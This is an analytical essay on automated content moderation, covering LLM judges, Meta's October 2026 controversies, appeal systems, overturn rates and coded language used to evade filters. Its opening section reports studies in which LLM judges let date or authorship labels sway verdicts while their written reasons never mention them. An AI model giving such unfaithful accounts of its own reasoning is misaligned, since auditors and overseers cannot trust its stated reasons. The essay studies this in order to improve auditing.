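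OpenAI deliberately applied no direct training pressure to what the model writes while reasoning, because it considers it critical to understand how these models decide. If training rewards a model for acceptable reasons, the model may learn to write them regardless of what drives its decision. Meta, in its experiments, rewarded the reasoning itself. This should make the reasons cite the right clauses more often, but it also makes them weaker evidence of how the model reached its decision.

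Software can catch an invented clause by searching for it in the policy. A reason that cites a real clause but omits what changed the verdict is harder to detect. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested for such omissions by giving six LLM judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, and asking which text in each pair was better and why. They labelled each text, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again without changing the texts.

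The researchers compared how often a judge chose the first text when it was labelled "new" with how often it chose the same text when it was labelled "old". If a judge picked the first text in 65 of 100 pairs under one labelling and 35 under the other, the shift was 30 percentage points, and at least 30 verdicts must have depended on the label. The researchers also counted how often the written reasons mentioned the dates.

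| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift, creative texts | Reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on the creative texts and never mentioned the dates. Preferring a recent answer to a factual question can be sensible, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but there is much less reason to prefer a recent short story. The risk of outdated information also doesn't explain why the judges didn't mention the date. Gemma and Qwen often did mention it for factual answers, which would have helped an auditor notice the bias, but they still had large shifts.

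Labels that named a human, an LLM or an unknown source as the author also influenced verdicts, but the stated reasons hardly ever mentioned these labels. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier experiment, found that AI judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. A fair judge might give the same reasons, so the omission is difficult to spot from the text alone.

These results may not fully apply to moderation. The models are old, the task was to compare two texts, and the judges had to give a concise reason alongside their choice, which left little room for detail. Moderation models such as gpt-oss-safeguard reason at length before they return a label. But moderation prompts can contain similar cues, such as the account's stated country in Meta's template, and a model influenced by the country could still give a reason that refers only to the post. An auditor would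 have to change the country and rerun the case to test whether it affected the decision.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tests a possible remedy in which the judge commits to its evidence, then scores the texts, and only then ranks them. In moderation, the model could quote the relevant words of a post before deciding whether they break a rule. A reviewer could check that the quotation is accurate, but not that those words determined the decision.

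### How an unreliable rationale can still help

A stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't describe what caused the verdict. Courts publish reasons so that others can check whether the law supports the outcome, and readers don't expect an opinion to record every influence on the judge. A moderation rationale can likewise help an auditor check a decision against the policy. If the model writes that the user asked for money, but the post offers an inhaler for free, the auditor can see the error in seconds. An auditor can also sort thousands of decisions by the policy clause cited in each and find one that the model keeps misreading.

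Posts that condemn hateful language often quote it, and models confuse them with hateful posts. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports tests by computer scientist Kristina Gligoric and colleagues in which LLMs typically failed to tell such counterspeech from the speech it opposed in at least 15–20% of cases. Prompting the models to reason step by step substantially reduced these errors. A reviewer could also see what had gone wrong if a model's rationale treated a quoted insult as the author's own view.

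A rationale is much less useful to someone who alleges discrimination. Suppose a model removes one candidate's posts for minor breaches but leaves up a rival's posts with similar breaches. Every removal might come with a correct reason, but the treatment would still be unequal. An investigator would have to compare similar posts by both candidates, including those the model allowed.

### No Kings

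Meta faced accusations of political bias in both the United States and Brazil in October 2026. These cases were hard to explain partly because several of the systems involved weren't evaluating content.

At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump. Thousands of events to encourage early voting were taking place that day. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m., according to Legum (2026) in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*.

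That evening Meta's spokesman Andy Stone apologised for an automated error and said that accounts which "post, share or comment at very high frequencies" can trigger Meta's systems. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Stone gave a different explanation. He said Meta's network security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags, and that its activity had roughly quadrupled in intense bursts. *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) quotes him as saying that the requests "resembled automated bot traffic".

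The second explanation fits the coalition's objection, since an account can read thousands of pages without posting anything. It also came after Instagram's engineers had investigated, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). The change could therefore be an honest correction, but that would mean Meta publicly named a trigger before it knew what the trigger was. Only Meta has the traffic logs, so outsiders can't verify either version. When Legum asked whether the Trump administration or allied groups had contacted Meta about No Kings, the company did not answer and referred him to Stone's second post.

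In either version, the software reacted to a pattern of activity regardless of what the posts said, so a better reading of the content policy wouldn't have prevented the suspension. Having a person review the decision before the system suspended a prominent account might have prevented it.

### Brazil's electoral court

The dispute in Brazil began before the presidential runoff of 25 October between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. In a complaint to the Superior Electoral Court on 10 October, Lula's campaign accused Meta of favouring Bolsonaro through biased algorithms and AI restrictions. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) gives one example in which Meta's automatic translation turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president".

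The court ordered Meta on 15 October to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. It found Meta's first response insufficient, and on 19 October it gave the company 24 hours to prove that it hadn't restricted either candidate. The daily fine would double if Meta failed, according to MercoPress's *Meta races the clock* (2026). Meta's filing listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

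In a separate investigation, the court demanded technical explanations from Meta and X on 22 October. The demand covered their use of AI, the distribution of political content, electoral advertising and the removal of posts, according to Xinhua's *Brazil's electoral court seeks explanations from Meta, X ahead of runoff* (2026). The companies again had 24 hours to respond, and they had to explain any differences in how they treated the candidates.

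Meta denied any bias and said it does not "suppress content to disadvantage any side". ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026) gives the company's explanations for several incidents. The table adds the translation error, the American suspensions, and a figure Meta gave Brazil's federal prosecutors.

| Incident | System involved | Did it judge content against a rule? |
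|---|---|---|
| No Kings suspension | Network security | No |
| Latinos Con Angie suspension | Not specified | Unknown |
| "Prisoner" translated as "president" | Automatic translation | No |
| View counts on Instagram's short videos froze in over 100 countries | View counter | No |
| Campaigns couldn't turn existing posts into advertisements for a day | Advertising tool | No |
| Meta AI blocked some images of Lula a day before it blocked those of Bolsonaro | Limits on image generation | Yes |
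| Over 206,000 items blocked between 1 and 5 October | Enforcement of electoral rules on AI content | Yes |

The last entry is the closest to ordinary content enforcement, and it has the weakest explanation. *On Eve of Vote, Brazil’s Federal Prosecution Office Demands Answers from Meta* (Martins, 2026) reports that prosecutors found Meta had applied most of these blocks without individual justification or under criteria meant for serious offences such as terrorism. Users therefore get either no reason or one that is probably wrong.

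In internal messages reported by the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, Meta employees acknowledged that the company's systems had restricted Lula's accounts from boosting certain posts, which complicates Meta's denial. Its engineers attributed the restrictions to system failures and automated errors. Meta also didn't explain why its systems had recommended Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels to users, which the court had ruled illegal. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and complained that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

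Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta hadn't fully complied with the court's orders, including the requirement to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. They argued that the errors differed by candidate, which undermined the explanation that they were technical. But a technical fault can affect candidates unequally without anyone intending it, for example if a filter recognises one candidate's name more reliably than the other's. Calling the errors technical may answer an accusation of deliberate interference, but it doesn't establish that Meta treated the candidates equally.

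Meta may have no document that answers the prosecutors' question, because a language model can treat candidates differently without having a separate setting for each. Auditors could learn more by taking 1,000 posts, swapping the candidates' names and running both versions through the model, leaving out any posts that the swap made false or absurd. If the model blocked 40 posts about Lula and 12 otherwise identical posts about Bolsonaro, it would be treating the candidates unequally, whatever reasons it wrote. The recommendation system and advertising tools would need separate tests.

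Lula won the runoff with 51.8% of the valid votes. As of 3 November the court hadn't decided whether to fine Meta, and a civil suit by the federal prosecutors was pending.

### Whether users think the process is fair

Even a correct decision can seem unfair if the user doesn't understand it or trust whoever made it. Researchers use the term "procedural justice" for the fairness of the process, as distinct from the outcome. Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School reviewed studies published since 2022 and found that people generally consider automated moderation less trustworthy than human moderation, although the automated systems in those studies weren't all LLMs.

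Katsaros and his collaborators then ran their own experiments, in which participants played users whose posts had been removed. Some judged decisions made by an LLM. Others could consult AI agents that explained the decision and guided them through the platform's policy and procedures. Participants again rated LLMs below people as moderators, but the researchers concluded that LLMs can build trust by explaining decisions rather than making them. Bernard's account gives the direction of these results but no sample sizes or scores, so it's unclear whether the benefit of an explanation outweighs the distrust of an automated decision.

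The participants also had no real account at stake, and someone who has lost a business page may be much harder to reassure. And an experiment on trust doesn't test whether the explanation is true. If a chatbot receives only the post and the policy, it can explain how the rule might apply, but it has to guess why another system removed the post. A fluent guess could increase trust in a wrong decision, so the chatbot should at least receive the original decision record and say when that record doesn't show what triggered the removal.

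### Disclosure without a guide for evaders

Platforms have a legitimate reason to withhold some details. If Meta published the exact request rate at which its security software suspends an account, people who run bots would stay just below it. If the invented website told sellers that the word "inhaler" had triggered a removal, some of them would write "puffer" next time.

This argument applies mainly to triggers. The rules are already public, and telling Nixon that software had suspended her page would have done little to help anyone running fake accounts. The argument is also weaker for large operations, which can open hundreds of accounts and find a threshold by trial and error. An ordinary user sees one decision and can't run such tests, so secrecy may leave honest users less informed than professional spammers.

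Platforms could give the sensitive details to auditors rather than the public. Brazil's federal prosecutors recommended that Meta hire an independent firm to examine how its moderation algorithms had worked over the previous two months. André Boselli of the free-speech group Article 19 called the idea "very unprecedented", but noted that Meta is not legally obliged to follow the recommendation. In the EU, the DSA already provides for audits and for researchers' access to data. A platform can ask to change a researcher's request if it would expose a serious security weakness.

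Publishing test results carries less risk, because knowing how often campaign accounts are wrongly suspended doesn't help anyone avoid suspension. Before an election, a platform could publish these figures along with the results of tests that swap candidates' names. An October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which Wallace cites, found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or are tested.

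Delay can also make disclosure safer. Once engineers have replaced a threshold, the old one is of little use to spammers, so the company can tell affected users what happened. During an election, though, an explanation that arrives after the vote is too late to help an affected candidate. A court can require the company to disclose the details confidentially within hours, if it has kept records that explain the decision.

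## Appeals against automated decisions

A user who disagrees with a removal or a ban can usually ask the platform to reconsider. If the appeal succeeds, the platform restores the post or account, and engineers can use the mistake to retrain a classifier or to find a rule that a model repeatedly misapplies. Appeals are useful only if the second decision is better than the first, and they don't reveal mistakes that no one appeals.

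### The steps of an appeal

Suppose the invented website removes a post offering an inhaler spacer. When the user appeals, the case can go through several more steps.

| Step | Who decides | Can a model decide again? |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | A model alone, or a person after a model's flag | – |
| Check on whether the user may appeal | Usually software | Yes, by closing a late or repeated appeal |
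| New decision by the platform | A person, a model or both | Yes, by judging the post again or advising the reviewer |
| Independent dispute body (EU only) | The body's own experts | No |
| Court | A judge | No |

YouTube says a person reviews every appeal against a content decision. The uploader can give reasons, and a senior reviewer who didn't make the original decision then upholds or reverses it, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The rules are stricter for people who lose a whole channel. They have a year to appeal, but YouTube reviews only one appeal per termination and answers further attempts with an automatic email.

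A platform could instead send the spacer post back through the same model with the same prompt. It would usually get the same answer, and a different answer might only reflect random variation between runs. A second automated decision is more useful if the model receives new information, such as the user's explanation that a spacer contains no medicine.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

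The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses. It is easily confused with the share of all decisions that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, and 100 of those removals are wrong. Half of the 100 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and so do 5% of the other 900. That makes 95 appeals, and reviewers who make no mistakes reverse 50 of them. The overturn rate is about 53%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. The other 50 wrongful removals stay in place because nobody appealed them.

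With perfect reviewers, the overturn rate depends on the share of removals that are wrong ($e$) and on how often users appeal against wrongful removals ($a_w$) and correct ones ($a_c$):

$$\text{Overturn rate} = \frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_c}$$

In every row below, 100 of the 1,000 removals are wrong.

| Situation | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Wrongful removals left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
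| The example above | 95 | 50 | 53% | 50 |
| The form is hard to find, and four in five would-be appellants give up | 19 | 10 | 53% | 90 |
| 30% of correctly removed users appeal too | 320 | 50 | 16% | 50 |
| Reviewers reject four in five valid appeals | 95 | 10 | 11% | 90 |

A platform could therefore make appeals much harder without changing its overturn rate. In the last row, the overturn rate is close to the true error rate only because the reviewers make so many mistakes.

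YouTube's own figures show how more appeals can lower the overturn rate while barely changing the share of removed videos that YouTube reinstates. In early 2020, uploaders appealed about 2.7% of video removals, and YouTube reversed 25% of those it reviewed. In another quarter, for which Google lists 9.46 million removals, uploaders appealed 5.1% and YouTube reinstated 72,301 videos, or 15% of the number appealed. YouTube reinstated 0.7% of all removed videos in the early 2020 quarter and 0.8% in the other.

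### What platforms report

EU users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

The reversal rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that the largest platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. TikTok reversed 46.2%, Snapchat 11.8% and YouTube 9.6%. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5%, perhaps because sellers can supply a missing document or correct a listing. Such a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the first decision was unreasonable.

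The act requires platforms to report error rates for their automated systems, though Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the act provides to a self-graded error rate. TikTok's figures show how different the two measures can be. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, equal to 6% of the roughly 112 million removals it reported for the same six months. The 6% is only a rough comparison, because people can also complain about other decisions, such as a refusal to remove something they reported.

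YouTube's low rate could mean that its removals are accurate, its reviewers are strict, or many appeals are hopeless. The act allows platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly file baseless ones. By Maynard's count, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions in that half-year. These suspensions keep the queue manageable, but they may prevent a user who has filed several bad appeals from contesting a real mistake.

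### Independent dispute bodies

Under Article 21 of the act, EU users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform, but very few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided. Maynard suggests that only the stronger cases may get this far, or that platforms may be too lenient when reviewing their own decisions. Another possible explanation, based on the records of one such body in Dublin, is that nobody outside the platform had seen the content in most cases.

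Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. When the centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own policies. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review of the content | 1,714 | 17% |
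| Upheld after review of the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Platforms lost 88% of all these cases, but only 59% of those in which the centre reviewed the content. Default decisions have also become more common, up from roughly half of the decisions in the centre's first report, judging by RTÉ's summary. This increase may explain much of the rise in the dispute bodies' overall overturn rate, which the Commission put at 52% for the first half of 2025.

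Defaults are most common in disputes over suspended accounts. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions, and Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of them. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. YouTube objected in October 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to The Sun Malaysia. The two have since agreed on terms, and YouTube has begun sending content.

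Across all platforms, the centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and overturned 35%. That rate may not apply to the thousands of suspensions it couldn't review, since the platforms determined which ones it saw. They might find it easiest to supply content when the violation is obvious.

A user who wins by default may still get nothing. The centre's decisions aren't binding. Platforms must engage with them in good faith, but don't consistently report whether they have complied. Some platforms do act on the decisions. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the picture in March 2026 after losing the dispute.

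People can also ask the dispute bodies to review a platform's decision to leave up a post they reported. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of these decisions after reviewing the content, and 70% of those about hate speech. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes, most of which concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms hadn't assessed at all. Campaign groups choose which posts to submit, so 84% isn't Meta's or TikTok's error rate in Slovak, but it is a reason for the platforms to look for more mistakes in that language.

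### Banned users who met only chatbots

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a CBC News report that within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again. She then paid $14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription she believed included human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her request. She told The Canadian Press that she had not reached a person at Meta.

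Nobody outside Meta knows whether that ban was a mistake. Ault suspects somebody had tried to break into her account, and Meta hasn't said which rule she broke. In a clearer case, Instagram banned the business account of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, in June 2025 after she posted a video of herself with her daughter, and it rejected her appeal. Meta restored the account and admitted the error only after ABC News in Australia contacted the company.

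The New York Times described similar cases in July 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, lost accounts with nearly a million followers over alleged fraud. Meta refused her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. Constantin, who summarises the newspaper's reporting, adds that more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

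Meta said in March that people make the final decision on such appeals. Ault's experience is hard to reconcile with that, unless a person rejected her appeal within minutes or software closed the case before anyone at Meta treated it as an appeal. Hanson's week-long wait doesn't show that a person decided the appeal, because an automated refusal can also be delayed in a queue.

Meta told the Times that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, and that its newer tools make fewer mistakes than people. That may be a fair defence of the newer tools, but it concerns the original bans, not the appeals. Meta could answer the complaint by publishing how many account appeals software closes without human review.

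### The Oversight Board's first account case

In June 2026 Meta's Oversight Board ruled for the first time on a permanent ban. The decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticized Meta for acting on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, a route most users don't have.

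The Board also received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who had lost accounts. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material or had refused their appeals within moments. The Board treats these comments as anecdotal, and people with a grievance are more likely to write in. It nevertheless concluded that an appeal isn't effective if it puts the same information through the same automated process. It wants users to be able to give written reasons and platforms to prioritise human review in borderline cases. These measures matter most where one wrongly identified violation can end an account.

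The Board also found a large gap in Meta's penalties. Instagram can stop a user from broadcasting live for a set period, but it doesn't suspend accounts temporarily for breaking content rules, so the next step is a permanent ban. A mistaken one-month suspension that let the user read but not post would be easier to put right than a mistaken permanent ban.

The decision was a pilot and contains no formal recommendations. The Board's rules still don't let users appeal to it over a lost account, so it depends on Meta to refer such cases. On 2 December the Board announced another referred case, about an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders. A human reviewer had assessed that picture, and the user never appealed, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Internal experts had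 also reviewed the account in the June case. Neither case involves the situation that most worries the commenters, in which software both bans an account and rejects the appeal.

### YouTube's terminated channels

YouTube faced similar accusations in November 2025. According to Creator Handbook, it had terminated the channel of Enderman, a technology creator with more than 350,000 subscribers, after an automated system allegedly linked the channel to another flagged account. YouTube later reinstated the channel. Other creators said YouTube had rejected their appeals within minutes, although its support team had written on 8 November that "appeals are manually reviewed" (quoted by PPC Land).

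On 13 November YouTube announced that its staff had checked hundreds of the cases circulating on social media, upheld the vast majority of the terminations, overturned a handful and found no bugs. The violations included mass uploads of auto-generated videos and of clips copied from other creators, according to PPC Land. The check is evidence that many of the complaints were unfounded, but YouTube was judging its own decisions and outsiders can't repeat it. The reversals also count against the appeals process if those creators had already used their only appeal. Search Engine Journal reports that some creators recovered their channels only after attracting attention on X or Reddit.

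Some of the very fast replies are automatic emails to people who appeal more than once, but that wouldn't explain a fast refusal of a first appeal. Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted* reports that the animator Nani Josh, who lost a channel with 650,000 subscribers that month, said YouTube had rejected his appeal in five minutes.

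PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that YouTube had admitted using AI to help process creators' appeals. This doesn't necessarily contradict the promise of manual review. The AI might only sort the queue, or it might play a much larger role by recommending a verdict that a person accepts with one click. YouTube terminated 12 million channels in 2025 but, as Creator Handbook notes, did not say how many it restored on appeal.

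### The legal right to human review

A platform in the EU may let software make the first decision, but if a user complains, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The rule doesn't apply to most small companies. EU data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Losing an account that provides someone's income is more likely to meet that test than losing a single comment.

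Article 20 is open to interpretation on how much a person must do. A strict reading requires a qualified employee to consider each complaint. A looser reading would let staff supervise a system that drafts all the decisions, checking a sample and stepping in when something looks wrong. The looser reading is hard to reconcile with the words "not solely" if nobody looks at a particular complaint before the platform rejects it.

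Regulators have so far paid more attention to whether users can appeal effectively than to who decides. On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had breached the act, partly because of their appeal systems, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission objected that users seemed unable to add explanations or evidence to an appeal. Its officials said they had hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms and that people had great difficulty contesting the blocking of a Facebook page, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*.

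A preliminary finding carries no penalty, and the company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The fines listed in PPC Land's (2026) July review of the Commission's record were against other companies, X (€120 million) and the shopping site Temu (€200 million). The independent auditors required by the act have been more critical of complaint handling. KPMG compared their reports and found that the content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, and it singled out Article 20 among them.

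### When the reviewer sees the model's verdict first

Human review of every appeal can still correct few errors if reviewers defer to the model. In the example of 1,000 removals, independent reviewers would reverse the removal in 50 of the 95 appeals. If the screen shows "violation, 97% confidence" above each post, and reviewers accept that verdict in 30 of the 50 cases where it is wrong, they reverse only 20 removals and the overturn rate falls from 53% to 21%. A manager who saw only this drop might conclude that the model had improved.

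The simplest remedy is for reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the model's. If the two differ, the reviewer can then read the model's reasons and reconsider, or pass the case to a colleague. This lets reviewers use details the model detected, such as a coded term for a drug, after forming their own view of the case.

To decide an appeal, the reviewer needs the post, the user's explanation, the relevant part of the policy and enough knowledge of the language to understand all three. The reviewer also needs the authority to reverse the model's decision. If a company counts every reversal as a possible error by the reviewer, or sets a target of 60 appeals an hour, most reviewers will learn to agree with the model.

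A platform can test whether its reviewers decide appeals independently of the model by hiding the model's verdict in a random half of appeals and comparing the overturn rates of the two halves. A large difference would show that the verdict influences reviewers, but not whether it makes their decisions more accurate. To measure accuracy, the platform could mix in posts that specialists have already judged and count how many wrongful removals reviewers overturn with and without the verdict.

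Volume is a weaker excuse for automating appeals than for automating the first review of all content. TikTok decided about 84,000 complaints a day in the second half of 2025. At five minutes each, those complaints would take about 870 people working eight hours every day, and the company reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026. Reviewing every complaint properly would take a large share of that workforce, but TikTok could do it without having people review the hundreds of millions of videos that users upload each day.

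## How users and models adapt to the enforcer

Many users never need to appeal, because they change what they write before a platform can remove it. Some drop the part that breaks the rule, while others keep it but disguise the wording so the platform's software doesn't recognise it. A model trained against an automated judge can also learn to do either, even if nobody intends it.

### Strategic classification

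Computer scientists study this behaviour as strategic classification. In the setup that *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) describes, developers train a classifier on ordinary examples, and people alter their behaviour once it is in use. A test on old posts can therefore overstate how well the classifier will work. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) gives the standard formula for a person's choice, here applied to a post:

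$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\ \big[\gamma f(z) - c(x, z)\big]$$

The user starts with post $x$ and can turn it into any version $z$ at a cost of $c(x,z)$. The function $f(z)$ is 1 if the platform leaves that version up and 0 if the platform removes it. The user values having a post stay up at $\gamma$. If the platform would remove the original, the user changes it whenever some version that would stay up costs less than $\gamma$.

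Suppose the invented website bans insults as well as medicine sales, and two users each expect to make £10 from an advertisement. One is selling a lamp but insults a previous buyer in the text, and the other is selling a prescription inhaler. Either could disguise the offending words, which would cost £2 because some buyers wouldn't understand the advertisement. The disguise gets past the website's model 60% of the time, so using it is worth £6 − £2 = £4 on average.

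| User | Value of removing the violation | Value of disguising it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp seller | £10 − £1 = £9 | £4 | Delete the insult |
| Inhaler seller | £10 − £10 = £0 | £4 | Disguise the inhaler |

The lamp seller's change removes the harm, but the inhaler seller's removes only the signal the model relied on. The website removes fewer posts in both cases, so a drop in removals could reflect either change. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) makes the same distinction between changing a causal feature, which is improvement, and changing a non-causal one, which is gaming. In the fuller model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people likewise improve when that takes little effort and manipulate when improvement takes a lot. Enforcement should therefore do more to change the behavior of people who break a rule casually than of people whose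 whole purpose is to break it.

A platform can adjust its threshold in advance to account for disguised posts. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions about costs, the best response is to shift the threshold by the most that anyone can profitably change their score. If the platform removes posts that score 0.90 or more, and users can profitably lower a score by up to 0.10, it should start removing posts at 0.80. A post that began at 0.92 can get no lower than 0.82, so the platform still removes it. But a user whose permitted post scores 0.85 must now reword it too, and will lose the post if they don't know to do so.

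These models usually assume that people know exactly how the classifier works, but social media users mostly have to guess, and many guess wrong.

### Coded language

"Algospeak" refers to the substitutes users write for words they expect a platform to penalise, such as "unalive" for "die". In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese film-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the channels altered some words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Words about killing were altered most often, in 5.5% of their appearances. Added together, Zhao's counts for all topics show that creators wrote the words in his dictionary normally about 97% of the time. The true rate of alteration in these videos is higher because he counted only one kind of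 altered spelling, but other videos may need fewer substitutes because film recaps are unusually violent.

The creators often avoided rules that may not have applied to them. They altered words such as "first" and "most" more than 10,000 times, apparently because Chinese advertising law bans absolute claims about products. A vice president of Douyin has said that the platform's restrictions on wording apply to online selling, not to ordinary users, and that a well-known substitute for "money" is based on a rumour. Zhao also restored the original words in a sample of captions and ran them through two commercial tools that creators use to check for sensitive terms. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and produced thousands of flags on unaltered words. The mismatch suggests that creators can't reliably find out which words are safe, though the other 110 weren't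 necessarily safe, because neither tool reproduces Douyin's own moderation.

Clearer rules seem to produce more selective changes. Creators' overall alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in videos with a paid advertisement, although Zhao had expected them to be more cautious there. But the rate was higher for superlatives, which the law and the platform explicitly warn advertisers about. It was 3.0%, compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. Only 498 videos contained paid advertisements, so this is a small part of the evidence.

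Moderation can burden people discussing legitimate subjects, who disguise their wording to avoid suppression. *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs* describes a sexual health educator who began using substitute words after TikTok flagged or removed many of her videos. She also lost her account. In the University of Illinois interview *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), a linguist reported that TikTok users of all backgrounds censor their own language, but that those most afraid of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* warns that coded wording can make health information unclear or hard to find for people seeking advice on using drugs more safely.

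Rule-breakers use the same kind of language. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) covers 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users of four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. The platform's filter had masked part of 88,273 messages, or about 4%. An LLM marked 7,254 of 38,856 blocks of conversation as potentially unsafe, and the researchers read these and confirmed that grooming, harassment and violent language had got past the filter. The filter checked each message separately and missed intentions that became clear only over a conversation. The researchers also studied 94 users whose messages the filter had already masked, and found that these users reworded their messages and carried on. A drop in one user's filtered messages is therefore poor evidence of better behaviour. The researchers stopped adding users when no new patterns appeared,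 so the 94 cases don't show what share of filtered users give up instead.

Blocking an obvious word can steer people away from help. Haime and Biddle (2025), in *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms*, searched four platforms for terms related to mental health. Instagram, TikTok and Tumblr returned no results for plain searches about suicide and self-harm and offered sources of support, but coded terms led to more graphic and harmful material on all three. This was a walkthrough by two researchers, so it doesn't measure how many people encounter such material. A study of self-harm communities on TikTok, *Digital mental health and hidden support*, found that none of the posts it analysed carried the platform's sensitive-content warning, possibly partly because their language was indirect.

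A disguise also has a limit, because the intended readers have to understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) altered 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation to different degrees, producing 700 items, and tested seven language models on them. Heavier alteration generally made the models worse at both detecting the misinformation and recovering the original words. The study tested comprehension only on models, so it is unknown when human readers would lose the meaning. Someone writing for the general public would probably reach this limit sooner than someone writing for a small group with a shared vocabulary.

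Such a group can use codes to mark who belongs as well as to avoid removal. Far-right accounts on TikTok do both, according to VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025). In the model, this added benefit offsets part of the cost $c$, so these users might keep their codes even if a platform stopped enforcing the rule.

### False and biased reports

People other than the author can also change the evidence about a post. If a platform treats many user reports as a sign of a violation, a hostile group can supply the reports. Each report takes only a click, and the author can lose the post or the account. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) describes mass reporting as a tactic that campaigns often use to make political and other influential figures less visible. It gives no figures for how often this happens or succeeds, and only platforms have the records to count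 it.

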